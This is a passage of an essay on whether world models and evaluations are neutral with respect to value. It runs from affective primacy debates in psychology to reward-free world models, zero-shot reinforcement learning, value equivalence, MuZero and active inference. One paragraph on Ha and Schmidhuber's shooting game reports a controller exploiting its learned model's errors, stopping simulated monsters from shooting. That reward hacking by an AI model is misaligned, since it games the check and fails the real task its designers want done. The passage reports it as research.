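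Melnikoff and Kurdi leave open how the knowledge affects the automatic reaction. People may consult their model automatically, or they may use it beforehand to imagine what would happen and store new values as a result. In either case, the participants had a goal throughout the 20 rounds in which they learned how the machine worked, so the experiments can't show whether they would have learned it without one.

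### Zajonc and Lazarus on what comes first

Robert Zajonc believed that at least some evaluations need no prior knowledge of this kind. In *Feeling and Thinking: Preferences Need No Inferences* (1980), he argued that people can like or dislike something before they know what it is. He also thought that feeling and thinking are partly independent systems.

His best-known evidence came from a 1980 paper with William Kunst-Wilson, *Affective discrimination of stimuli that cannot be recognized*. They showed 24 people irregular octagons for one millisecond at a time, too briefly to see them clearly. Each octagon appeared five times. Later the participants saw pairs of octagons, one old and one new, and said which they preferred and which they had seen before. They correctly identified the old octagon 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60 per cent of the time.

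The experiment shows that people can prefer something they can't recognise. It doesn't show that the preference came before any representation of the octagons, because the participants' visual systems had to register the old shapes and retain some trace of them for the participants to prefer them. The octagons had no particular value for anyone at the start, so a record of neutral shapes seems to have produced the liking, which is closer to the order that defenders of neutrality propose.

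Richard Lazarus replied in 1982 that emotion always depends on an appraisal of what a situation means for a person's well-being. He argued that this appraisal can be rapid, unconscious and incomplete, so a lack of conscious recognition doesn't rule it out. He also doubted that a slight preference for an octagon was an emotion. Zajonc answered in 1984 that if nobody can observe these appraisals, nobody can show that they are absent. Much of the disagreement was about whether "cognition" includes everything the visual system does or only deliberate thought. Some visual processing obviously happens before a person likes what they see, but the liking can come before any deliberate thought.

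In *Semantic categorization precedes affective evaluation of visual scenes* (2010), Nummenmaa, Hyönä and Calvo briefly showed people pairs of pictures and asked them to look towards a target, which was sometimes the picture with an animal and sometimes the pleasant or unpleasant picture. People could do both tasks in less than 220 milliseconds, but they were always faster at finding the animal. They also needed less viewing time to categorise a picture accurately than to evaluate it. The researchers concluded that people must recognise what is in a scene before they can evaluate it.

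The reaction times alone don't establish that conclusion. Deciding that a picture contains an animal might be easier than deciding that it is pleasant, even if the two processes run side by side. Lai, Hagoort and Casasanto found in *Affective Primacy vs. Cognitive Primacy* (2012) that their relative speed depends on the context in which people process a picture or a word. They considered the general question of which comes first badly posed. All these participants were also adults, so how quickly they recognise a dog is weak evidence about whether they needed feelings to learn what dogs are.

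### Shenhav's alternative interpretation

Someone who thinks feeling comes first could also accept most of these results but interpret them differently. Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, names Zajonc and de Sousa among the forerunners of his view that feeling is the only kind of value that drives motivated behaviour. He believes that people have an internal model of possible situations, and that every situation they can represent has affective features, including how pleasant and how arousing it is. A situation can also feel neutral.

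According to Shenhav, the feelings attached to the situations a person has in mind form a gradient, and people act to move towards better feelings and away from worse ones. Someone with a grant application to finish may think about winning the grant, missing the deadline, having lunch and reading a new email. Each thought brings a feeling, and together these feelings determine what the person does next. Deliberate planning works the same way, because when people choose to imagine a future situation, the feeling attached to it comes too.

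On this view, the maze would never have been without value to Tolman's rats, because each junction would have had some feeling attached to it, perhaps a nearly neutral one. The food on day 11 would have changed how those feelings varied across the maze. This interpretation predicts the same improvement on day 12 as Tolman's does. It also faces Haas's objection to the priority commitment, since a junction that seemed to have no value would be counted as having a neutral feeling.

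Shenhav's hypothesis is mainly about what makes people act, and leaves open how they came to tell situations apart. He compares affective features to perceptual ones such as colour and depth. But in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the feeling attached to the salt lever reversed overnight while the rats still knew which lever it was and what it predicted. If a feeling can change this much without disturbing the rest of the representation, it can accompany every situation an animal represents without being what the animal uses to tell them apart.

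## World models learned without reward, with goals added afterwards

Nobody can remove hunger, fear and curiosity from a rat while it learns a maze. But engineers can leave reward out of a network's training completely, and then see whether its world model is any use for a goal they add later. Most systems of this kind follow four steps:

1. Collect a record of observations and actions that contains no rewards.
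2. Train a network to predict what follows each action.
3. Specify a goal, either as a reward or as a picture of the desired result.
4. Search the model for actions that lead to the goal, or train a policy inside the model.

*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a version in which an encoder turns each camera image and a picture of the goal into latent states. The planner predicts the latent state that each candidate sequence of actions would lead to, and scores the sequence by how far that state is from the goal's. If someone showed the household robot a photograph of milk on the table, the robot would choose the actions whose predicted result best matched the photograph.

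### Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber followed these steps in *World Models* (2018), which predates the survey of the same name. They built a three-part agent for a car-racing video game. A program first drove the car at random 10,000 times. A vision network then learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers from which it could roughly redraw the frame. A memory network learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and a summary of the past. The third part, a controller that steered, accelerated and braked, learned from the game's score, which neither network received.

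The two networks together had about 4.8 million adjustable parameters, and the controller had 867. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks. A score of 900 counts as solving the game, and the best earlier result was 838. When the controller could use the compressed frames but not the memory network's summary, the agent averaged only 632. So what the memory network had learned by prediction greatly improved the agent's performance on a goal that network had never been trained on.

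In a second game, monsters shoot fireballs and the agent has to stay alive. This time the controller trained entirely in a simulation that the memory network generated, then survived about 1,100 steps in the real game, which counts as solved at 750. But the memory network's training signal was not quite neutral. The network also had to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame, and the agent's reward was the number of steps it survived. Although the loss contained no reward term, it therefore trained the network to predict the information needed to compute the reward.

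The controller also learned to exploit the model's mistakes. In early runs it found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the simulation more random. With the randomness set low, at 0.1, the agent survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. At 1.15 it survived 918 simulated steps and 1,092 real ones. Exploitation of model errors is a general problem when goals are added after the model is trained. A model is accurate about the situations in its data, but a planner looks for whatever situation the model rates best for the goal, and that rating may be wrong.

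The vision network's categories did not depend on reward, so it reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls of the shooting game but failed to reproduce some important road tiles in the racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber write that unsupervised learning "cannot, by definition, know what will be useful for the task at hand". They suggest that training the network to predict rewards too might fix this, but that it might then need retraining for a new task. They gave each model only one goal, so they did not test how replaceable the goals were.

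*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how later systems changed this design. The Dreamer agents merge vision and memory into one network, and another line of work replaces the memory network's prediction loss.

### V-JEPA 2 and its successors

Robots in real rooms are a harder test than video games. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video and trained an encoder to predict features of the hidden parts. This allowed the encoder to ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings to predict how those features change when a robot arm moves. The recordings included failures and successes, and had no labels for the task, the reward or the outcome.

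A person gives the arm a goal by showing it a picture. The planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, keeps the best, and samples again near them. After ten rounds, which take about 16 seconds, the arm makes the chosen movement and the planner starts again.

Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. The averages were:

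| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per task, a difference of one or two successes means little, but the model clearly learned enough about objects to be useful for goals it received only after training. Such a model therefore does not need a reward in its training signal for tasks of this kind.

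The tasks were short, though. Assran and colleagues explain that planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. People also helped the arm. For picking and placing, they gave it three pictures in turn, showing the object in its grip, near the target and in place. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

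A newer system needs only one picture. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, again without reward. As they used more computation, prediction error fell in a regular way and planning succeeded more often. On a real arm, bigger models were better at grasping, lifting, and picking and placing. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, although nobody had marked a closed gripper as important. Smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. One possible explanation is that a small model leaves out facts that improve its predictions only slightly, as Vakalis's models did, while a larger one has room for them.

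*Fast LeWorldModel* and V-JEPA 2-AC both treat a smaller distance to the goal picture as progress, so the distance serves as a value function, but training on prediction does not ensure that it measures progress well. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) points out that such planning works only if a smaller distance does mean progress. Suppose the household robot is in the garden, looking at the milk through the kitchen window. What it sees is very similar to the goal picture, but it may have to turn away and go round to the door to reach the milk.

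Several recent systems are designed to close this gap without introducing reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, note that predicting latent states does not explicitly encourage a model to keep the information a robot needs for control. They added one loss term for inferring which action led from one state to the next and another for matching the robot's physical position and motion. The model succeeded in 87 to 100 per cent of attempts on three simulated tasks, and the second term improved planning on all four tasks tested. Neither term uses reward, but together they build in the assumption that the robot's body and the effects of its actions matter. The model's categories therefore depend on what the robot can do, though not on its goals.

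Another difficulty is that the training record contains only the action somebody took in each situation, while a planner has to compare many that nobody took. *FIRM-WM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model designed to deal with this. It succeeded in 99.0, 92.7 and 88.0 per cent of attempts on three simulated tasks, compared with 89, 88 and 70 per cent for an earlier model, LeWM.

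### Exploring before the goal is known

The household robot has no internet video of its house, so it must collect its own data. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much exploration would prepare an agent for any goal. Their setting is a formal version of the maze without food.

In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, someone chooses a reward function, and the agent has to compute a good policy from its record without exploring further. Jin and colleagues proved that after enough episodes, their algorithm will, with high probability, succeed for every possible reward function, finding a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best achievable. This holds even if an opponent picks the rewards to make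 the agent fail.

The number of episodes depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the number of steps in an episode H, and ε. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the results are:

- For one reward known in advance, an agent needs about SAH²/ε² episodes.
- For any later reward, the algorithm needs at most about S²AH⁵/ε².
- For any later reward, every algorithm needs at least about S²AH²/ε² in the worst case.

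The first and last differ by a factor of S. An agent that knows its reward needs to estimate only the average value of each action's outcome. One that must be ready for any reward has to know how likely each action is to lead to each of the S states, because the reward might depend on any of them. For a building with a thousand states, that could mean a thousand times as much exploring.

These are worst-case results. Jin and colleagues prove the lower bound with an artificial environment where an action can lead to any of many states with almost equal probability, and the agent must measure tiny differences between actions. In a house, nearly every door leads to just one room, so the robot may need far less exploration than in the worst case.

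The extra factor also depends on requiring the agent to be ready for every possible reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an algorithm for the easier case in which the agent will face only N reward functions. The amount of experience it needs grows with S times the logarithm of N, instead of with S². The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so preparing for a thousand goals can take much less experience than preparing for all of them. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes the claim in its title for linear environments, where the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features. The extra factor disappears there, but someone must first supply the right features.

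Jin and colleagues' algorithm uses rewards to explore, but it doesn't favor any state over another. It goes through the states one at a time, and for each it invents a reward of 1 for getting there and 0 for everything else. An ordinary reinforcement learner then learns how to reach that state. The agent collects its data by picking at random among the policies it has learned this way. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) needs less exploration because it chooses actions that reduce the error in its value estimates for every policy under every reward.

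The guarantee does make one assumption about what the agent will care about, which is that no reward is below 0 or above 1. This makes it harmless for Jin and colleagues to let the agent ignore states that it could hardly ever reach even if it tried. The threshold is a probability of ε/(2SH²), so with ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the robot can ignore any state it could reach less than once in 20,000 attempts. If one of those states were a fall down a lift shaft with a reward of minus a million, ignoring it could matter a great deal.

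Their theory also starts from a given list of states. It shows that an agent can learn transition probabilities before it has a goal, but does not explain how the agent came to distinguish those states.

### Predictions that keep the old policy

An agent with transition probabilities must plan again for each new reward, which can be slow. The successor representation, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits to Peter Dayan (1993), does most of this computation in advance. For each pair of states, it stores the expected number of visits to the second state when the agent starts in the first, with later visits discounted. If M is the table of these numbers, r the list of rewards and V the list of values, then V = Mr.

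Suppose the household robot always drives along a corridor from A to B to C and then stays at C. The discount factor is 0.5, and the robot collects the reward of whatever place it is in, including the place where it starts. From A, it is at A now, which counts as 1. It is at B one step later, which counts as 0.5, and at C from then on, which counts as 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The full table is:

| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
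|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If C has a reward of 1 and the other places have none, the values of A, B and C are the numbers in the last column, 0.5, 1 and 2.

The robot can learn the table without reward, using an error much like the one in Q-learning. Each row should equal one visit to the current place plus half of the next place's row. For A, the row is (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 0.5, 0.5).

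Now the owner moves the reward from C to B. The robot can read the new values, 0.5, 1 and 0, from the middle column without any new experience. These are correct if the robot still drives on to C. But if it can stop at B, it can collect 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from there, and half of that, 1, from A. The stored predictions assume the old policy, so they give lower values than the robot could achieve from A and B.

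The table still reflects the old goal because it was learned from behaviour that the goal produced. This dependence is easy to overlook, since no reward appears in the table or its learning rule.

A finer table, with a row for each action in each place, would help a little. If the robot stays at B for one step and then resumes its old policy, it collects 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 1 for driving on immediately, so it would choose to stay at every step. But suppose B also has a side door to a lobby, the lobby has a door to a pantry, and the old policy always returns from the lobby to B. When the owner moves the reward to the pantry, going through the side door has a stored value of 0, the same as driving on to C. Reaching the pantry requires two departures from the old policy, and the table covers only one. A planner with transition probabilities would find the pantry.

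### One representation for many policies

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is meant to remove this dependence while still doing the computation in advance. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier define a zero-shot agent as one that, after a learning phase without reward, can solve any task in its environment instantly, without further learning or planning. V-JEPA 2-AC plans, so it is not zero-shot in this sense, although its developers use the term for robots working in unfamiliar laboratories.

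One method is the forward-backward representation, from *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). It learns a separate set of successor predictions for each of a large family of policies. A list of numbers, z, labels each task and the policy for it. Two networks do the predicting:

- The backward network B gives each place a list of numbers, which act as its address.
- The forward network F takes a place, an action and a task z, and summarises where the agent will go if it takes that action and then follows the policy for z.

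Multiplying F's list by a place's address, number by number, and adding the products gives the expected discounted number of visits to that place. The policy for z always takes the action for which F multiplied by z is highest. When someone supplies a reward, the agent computes z by multiplying each place's address by the reward there and adding the results.

In the corridor, the addresses could be (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. A reward of 1 at B then gives z = (0, 1, 0), and F at B is (0, 2, 0) for staying and (0, 1, 1) for driving on. Multiplied by z, these give 2 and 1, so the robot stays. If the reward is at C instead, z is (0, 0, 1), and F at B is (0, 1.5, 0.5) for staying one more step and (0, 1, 1) for driving on. These now give 0.5 and 1, so the robot drives on. The old policy no longer determines the answer, because the robot has predictions for both policies.

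If the networks learn these relations exactly, the agent has the best policy for every reward. Exact learning requires each address to have as many numbers as there are places to distinguish. A robot with a camera can receive millions of different images, so if its addresses have a hundred numbers, it has to approximate. If two situations have the same address, no later reward can make the agent treat them differently.

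Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested this method on a standard set of simulated control tasks. Given good data, it reached 85 per cent of the performance of agents trained with the reward. They also tested successor features, an alternative that predicts chosen features of future states rather than the states themselves. Laplacian eigenfunctions, an established mathematical construction, worked well as features, but several kinds of learned features gave inconsistent results. Performance therefore depended on what the representation kept, even though reward played no part in forming it.

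The method is hard to train because the forward network has to predict what each policy will do, while each policy depends on the forward network's predictions. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler algorithm that learns successor predictions only for the behaviour in the data, then derives better policies from them. *ABI* (2026) extends this idea from single actions to sequences of actions. In both, the predictions again assume the behaviour of whoever collected the data, which brings back some of the dependence that the forward-backward method was meant to remove.

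Another simplification is to train a network to predict its next latent state. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) finds that a network trained on prediction alone tends to collapse and then does badly on later tasks, but that it can compete with more complicated methods when an extra term keeps its features distinct from each other. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) reports that researchers have also extended zero-shot methods to controlling humanoid robots.

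### Where evaluation comes back

Nearly all of these systems have a neutral training signal, and several let people replace the goal. They differ more in the other two senses:

| System | Neutral training signal | Neutral data | Neutral categories | Replaceable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car | yes | yes, from random driving | yes, though some useful detail is lost | not tested |
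| V-JEPA 2-AC | yes | yes for the robot, but people chose the data | yes, as far as the robot's own goals go | for goals that a picture can show |
| Jin and colleagues' explorer | yes | yes, if seeking out every state is not a value | the designer supplies them | yes, for rewards between 0 and 1 |
| Successor representation | yes | only if the policy does not serve a goal | the designer supplies them | partly, because it keeps the old policy |
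| Forward-backward representation | no real reward, but many invented tasks | depends on who collected the data | limited by the size of the addresses | approximately |

People's values affected the V-JEPA 2 recordings, but the robot's can't have, because the recordings existed before the robot had any goal. Assran and colleagues searched a large collection of YouTube videos and selected scenes that resembled four existing datasets, which show such things as cooking and people handling objects. Training on the selected scenes led to an average score 1.4 points higher on recognition tests than training on the unselected ones, though three of the six tests came from the same datasets that had guided the selection. For the robot arm recordings, people operated the arm by remote control, presumably with some purpose in mind.

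De Sousa, Scheler and Haas make claims about the mind that does the learning, and V-JEPA 2-AC had no goals of its own while it learned. This holds even if, as a critic could argue, the model's standard of relevance came from the people who made the videos. The critic may be partly right, and it would be worth training such a model on footage from fixed cameras and randomly moving arms.

Zero-shot methods also depend on their data. Touati and colleagues repeated their tests on several existing records of experience to separate the quality of the representation from that of the exploration, and the 85 per cent figure is for a good record. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a training loss in which every average is over the states in such a record. A state missing from the record adds nothing to the loss, so the agent isn't trained to represent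 it well. Whoever trains a forward-backward agent also has to choose which tasks z to practise on, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) treats this choice as a way to improve results.

Random driving was enough to collect data for a racing game, but Ha and Schmidhuber expected it to fail in complicated environments, where an agent can reach some places only after it has learned to act skilfully. For example, a robot that moves at random may never open a cellar door and learn what is behind it. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested a curiosity bonus based on the memory network's prediction error. Their proposed procedure for such environments would also train the memory network to predict the task's reward.

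## World models with reward or preferences built in

Some engineers train a world model only on what matters to reward, without requiring it to predict sensor readings. Others keep those predictions but write the agent's preferences into the model as probabilities.

### Models that only have to get values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every agent has limited capacity, and that a model built to predict everything uses some of it on details the agent will never need. They propose judging a model by the results it gives in the Bellman update, the calculation a planner will use it for.

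Take a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number. The update replaces the number for state *s* with the reward expected on this step plus the discounted number for the state that follows:

new v(s) = average of [ r(s,a) + γ × v(s′) ]

The average covers the actions that π might choose and the next states that the model predicts. Repeating this update brings a planner's estimate ever closer to the value function of π. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if the update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

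Suppose the household robot is in a room with a television that shows one of 1,000 patterns, chosen at random at each step. The robot is either at the fridge, where it receives a reward of 1 per step, or at the window, where it receives nothing. When it tries to drive from the window to the fridge, it succeeds nine times in ten. A complete model has 2,000 states, one for each combination of place and pattern, so it needs 4 million transition probabilities per action. A model that leaves out the television has two states and needs four probabilities per action.

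Let v be 10 at the fridge and 5 at the window, with γ = 0.9. For a robot at the window that drives to the fridge, the small model gives 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5) = 8.55. The complete model averages over all 1,000 patterns, but each contributes the same amount, so it also gives 8.55. The two models give the same result for every policy and every function v that ignore the screen.

Even a model that wrongly assumes the picture on the screen never changes still gives 8.55. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result. If some feature of the environment never affects the value of the policies in question, a model can assign it any behaviour without making planning worse.

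Adding functions to the set removes this freedom. Suppose one added function, v, is 1 when the screen shows pattern 7 and 0 otherwise. If pattern 7 is showing now and the robot is at the window, the model with the frozen picture gives 0.9 and the complete model gives 0.0009, so they are no longer value-equivalent. Grimm and colleagues show that the more policies and functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify. Only a perfect model is right for every policy and function.

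### Comparison with prediction

This approach differs more from training on prediction when the screen's patterns appear in a fixed order than when they are random. With a fixed order, a predictor that tracks the current pattern can reduce its loss on the screen from about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, to zero. Training therefore pushes it to distinguish all 1,000 patterns, while a value-equivalent model can still ignore them. When the order is random, the current pattern doesn't help predict the next one, so a pure predictor doesn't need to remember it either. A network trained to reconstruct its input needs the current pattern even then, which is why *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) rejects reconstruction as a way to learn what matters for control.

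Grimm and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid of four rooms, a simple catching game and a pole-balancing task. They collected data with a random policy, then trained one model to maximize the probability of the observed transitions and another for value equivalence. They planned with each model and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. They also proved that the best predictor in a limited class of models may get some values wrong even when another model in the class gets them all right.

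These results give engineers a practical reason to build reward into a model when they know the goal in advance and the model's capacity is limited. They don't show that a world model must depend on reward. No real agent can model everything, as a critic of neutrality could point out, but the agent's values need not determine what it leaves out. Vakalis's experiments showed that models trained on a prediction loss also leave things out.

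### MuZero

MuZero is the best-known system to train its model this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected networks:

- The representation network turns past observations, such as recent board positions, into a latent state.
- The dynamics network takes a latent state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
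- The prediction network takes a latent state and estimates its value and which moves are promising.

MuZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations inside this model. To train the model, the program runs it forward for five steps along the moves played in a recorded game. At each step, the loss adds up the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy. The target for the reward is the actual reward. The target for the value is the result of the game or, in video games, the rewards that followed plus an estimate of those still to come. The target for the policy is the moves that the search preferred.

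None of these errors measures how well the model describes the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. It also set new records for average and median score across 57 Atari games. These results show that a model can support excellent planning without being trained to describe its surroundings.

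MuZero's training signal is not neutral, because reward is in the loss. It is harder to tell whether its categories are neutral. The loss lets the latent state drop whatever doesn't affect the score, but doesn't penalise keeping it. How much the state can drop depends on the game. In chess, almost any piece may affect who wins, so a model that predicts the winner well probably has to represent most of the board. In a video game, it can ignore the scenery. A goal that depends on nearly everything could therefore produce much the same categories as training on prediction alone would.

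Some of MuZero's successors again train the model to predict future latent states. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, EfficientZero adds a loss term that penalises the difference between the latent state the model predicted and the one it computes from the next real observation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls MuZero's model value-equivalent, but Grimm and colleagues (2021) use a stricter notion for planning, in which a model must give the correct value function for every policy in a set. If the set includes all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, then the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. But under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's loss limits the model's error for only the policy MuZero is currently following. When Grimm and colleagues also trained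 the model to predict values for some of MuZero's past policies, MuZero's median Atari score improved slightly.

### Bisimulation

Value equivalence compares models whose list of states is already given. Bisimulation, the test that merged the lit and dark rooms, produces that list by merging states that match in their rewards and in where they lead.

An engineer can find the merged groups by starting with a rough division and splitting groups where necessary. In the room with the television, dividing by reward first gives 1,000 fridge states and 1,000 window states. Driving to the fridge from any window state succeeds with probability 0.9, whatever is on the screen. The screen doesn't affect the other actions either, so neither group needs splitting and the 2,000 states merge into two.

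The corridor runs from A to B to C, with a reward only at C. The first division puts A and B together because neither has a reward. But B leads straight to C and A doesn't, so the engineer has to separate them.

An exact match is too strict a requirement for camera images, so researchers use a distance instead. In the corridor, the distance between two places is the difference in their rewards plus γ times the distance between the places that follow them. With γ = 0.5, B and C are 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 apart, and A and B are 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 apart. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* trains a network to place its latent states at distances like these, so that images of the same situation with different backgrounds are close together.

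*MICo* (2021) notes that such distances contain more information about the environment than value functions do. Suppose one cupboard gives the robot a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and another gives nothing now and 2 on the next step. With γ = 0.5, both are worth 1, but bisimulation distinguishes them because their immediate rewards differ. If the owner makes the robot more patient by raising γ to 0.9, the second cupboard becomes worth 1.8, and the robot's model already represents the two cupboards differently.

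Designers also have to decide how much a difference in reward should count compared with a difference in what happens next. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual bisimulation metric fixes these weights in advance, although the right balance changes with the task and the stage of training. They also show that this metric can't represent certain distinctions, and propose a version that adjusts its weights. The categories of such a model depend on both the agent's reward and how its designers measured similarity.

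### What is lost when the goal changes

If the owner now wants the robot to report every appearance of pattern 7, a model that merged the patterns is useless, just as a model with only "food" and "no food" was useless for finding light. The robot has to learn about the screen from new data or from old recordings, if anyone kept them.

A model built around reward can also contain false information that does no harm until the goal changes. In the grid of four rooms, one of the models in Grimm and colleagues' 2021 paper allowed many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid. Every policy still had exactly the right value in that model, because the errors cancelled out.

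Suppose a robot is sent to find food from a hall where the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the pantry. Both rooms have food, and the errand ends with a reward of 10 as soon as the robot reaches either one. A model with the two doors swapped gives the correct value for every policy. But if the owner then asks for laundry from the kitchen, a robot using that model goes to the pantry. The model distinguishes the rooms, but swapping the doors doesn't change the food reward, so learning from that reward can't correct the mistake.

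New goals usually require new behaviour, and MuZero's model is less reliable for behaviour unlike that in its training data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the video game Breakout. The more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data, the worse the model estimated its value. MuZero partly avoids this because its search favours moves that its policy network already prefers, where the model is more accurate. The study didn't change the reward, but if someone did, the network's preferred moves would be those that suited the old goal.

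Engineers can reduce these losses by training for more goals. In the hall, a single laundry reward in the kitchen would be enough to expose the swapped doors. With enough policies and functions, the correct updates completely determine the transition probabilities, so it is possible to recover a full model from value estimates. How replaceable a model's goals are therefore depends on how many goals its training covered, even if it never had a neutral training signal.

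### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, which applies the free energy principle to action, builds values into a model differently. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register, and it can correct a mismatch by changing either the prediction or the world. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gives Filan the example of a cup of tea in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Someone who predicts that they will be holding the cup but isn't holding it yet can make the prediction true by picking it up.

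As the dark-room objection showed, such an agent also needs preferences. The theory builds them into the agent's model by assigning high probability to the observations the agent prefers. In Kulveit's example, evolution has fixed the brain's prediction of a normal body temperature, so a person who gets cold can't learn to expect being cold. The mismatch remains until they act to get warm. Over time they also learn to expect to be wearing a jacket in cold weather, and this expectation works like a goal.

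Filan objects that a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas an unmet desire calls for changing the world. Suppose that next to the cup is a photograph of the person's hand holding it. Looking at the photograph would also fulfill the prediction that they will see the cup in their hand, but it wouldn't get them any tea. Kulveit answers that a still photograph wouldn't fit the person's other expectations. He accepts that a better illusion can succeed, as when people start to treat a rubber hand as their own after seeing it touched in time with their real one.

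### The agent that believes it is fed

A numerical example shows the same difficulty. Suppose a cat wants to be fed, and a designer encodes this preference in the cat's model as a probability of 0.9 that it is fed. The cat's stomach signals hunger 80 per cent of the time when the cat is hungry and 20 per cent of the time when it is fed. Going by past experience, the cat is fed half the time.

The cat now gets a hunger signal. If it starts from its experience, the probability that it is fed is:

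(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

If it starts from its preference, the probability is:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

In the second case, the cat concludes that it has probably eaten, so it has no reason to look for food. A second, independent hunger signal would lower the probability that it has eaten to 0.36. Strong evidence can therefore overcome the preference, but when evidence is weak, the cat believes what it wants to be true.

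The cat therefore needs two probabilities, 0.5 for working out whether it is fed now and 0.9 for choosing what to do next. Suppose walking to the bowl gives it a 0.8 chance of being fed and sleeping gives it a 0.1 chance. It can score each action by the average logarithm of the preferred probabilities:

- Walking to the bowl: 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.54
- Sleeping: 0.1 × ln 0.9 + 0.9 × ln 0.1 = −2.08

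The cat gets up because −0.54 is the higher score. The 0.9 affects its choice but not its belief about its stomach or its estimate of what each action would do. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) separates state estimation from control by time. Estimation uses past measurements to infer the present state, while control concerns future actions.

Kulveit doesn't think people fully separate what they believe from what they want. He expects the way the brain works to produce some wishful thinking. For example, someone who hopes to see a friend will more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. He suggests this could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued. If he is right, human world models are not neutral even about what is in front of people, though he offers this as a prediction of the theory and not as an experimental result. The bias would also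 come from how brains are built, and an engineer could build a robot differently.

### A separate variable for success

Control as inference, like active inference, treats choosing an action as a problem of probability, but it leaves the predictions alone and adds a variable for whether a step was optimal. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares the two frameworks. In the usual version of control as inference, the logarithm of the probability that a step is optimal equals the step's reward. The agent then assumes that its steps will be optimal and works out which actions it must be taking.

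We can set the probability of "optimal" at 0.9 when the cat is fed and 0.1 when it is hungry. The scores for walking and sleeping are again −0.54 and −2.08. But "fed" and "optimal" are now different variables, so the cat can be certain that it is hungry without contradicting its preference. If its owner wants it to lose weight, a designer can change the probabilities of "optimal" without changing what the cat knows about bowls and stomachs.

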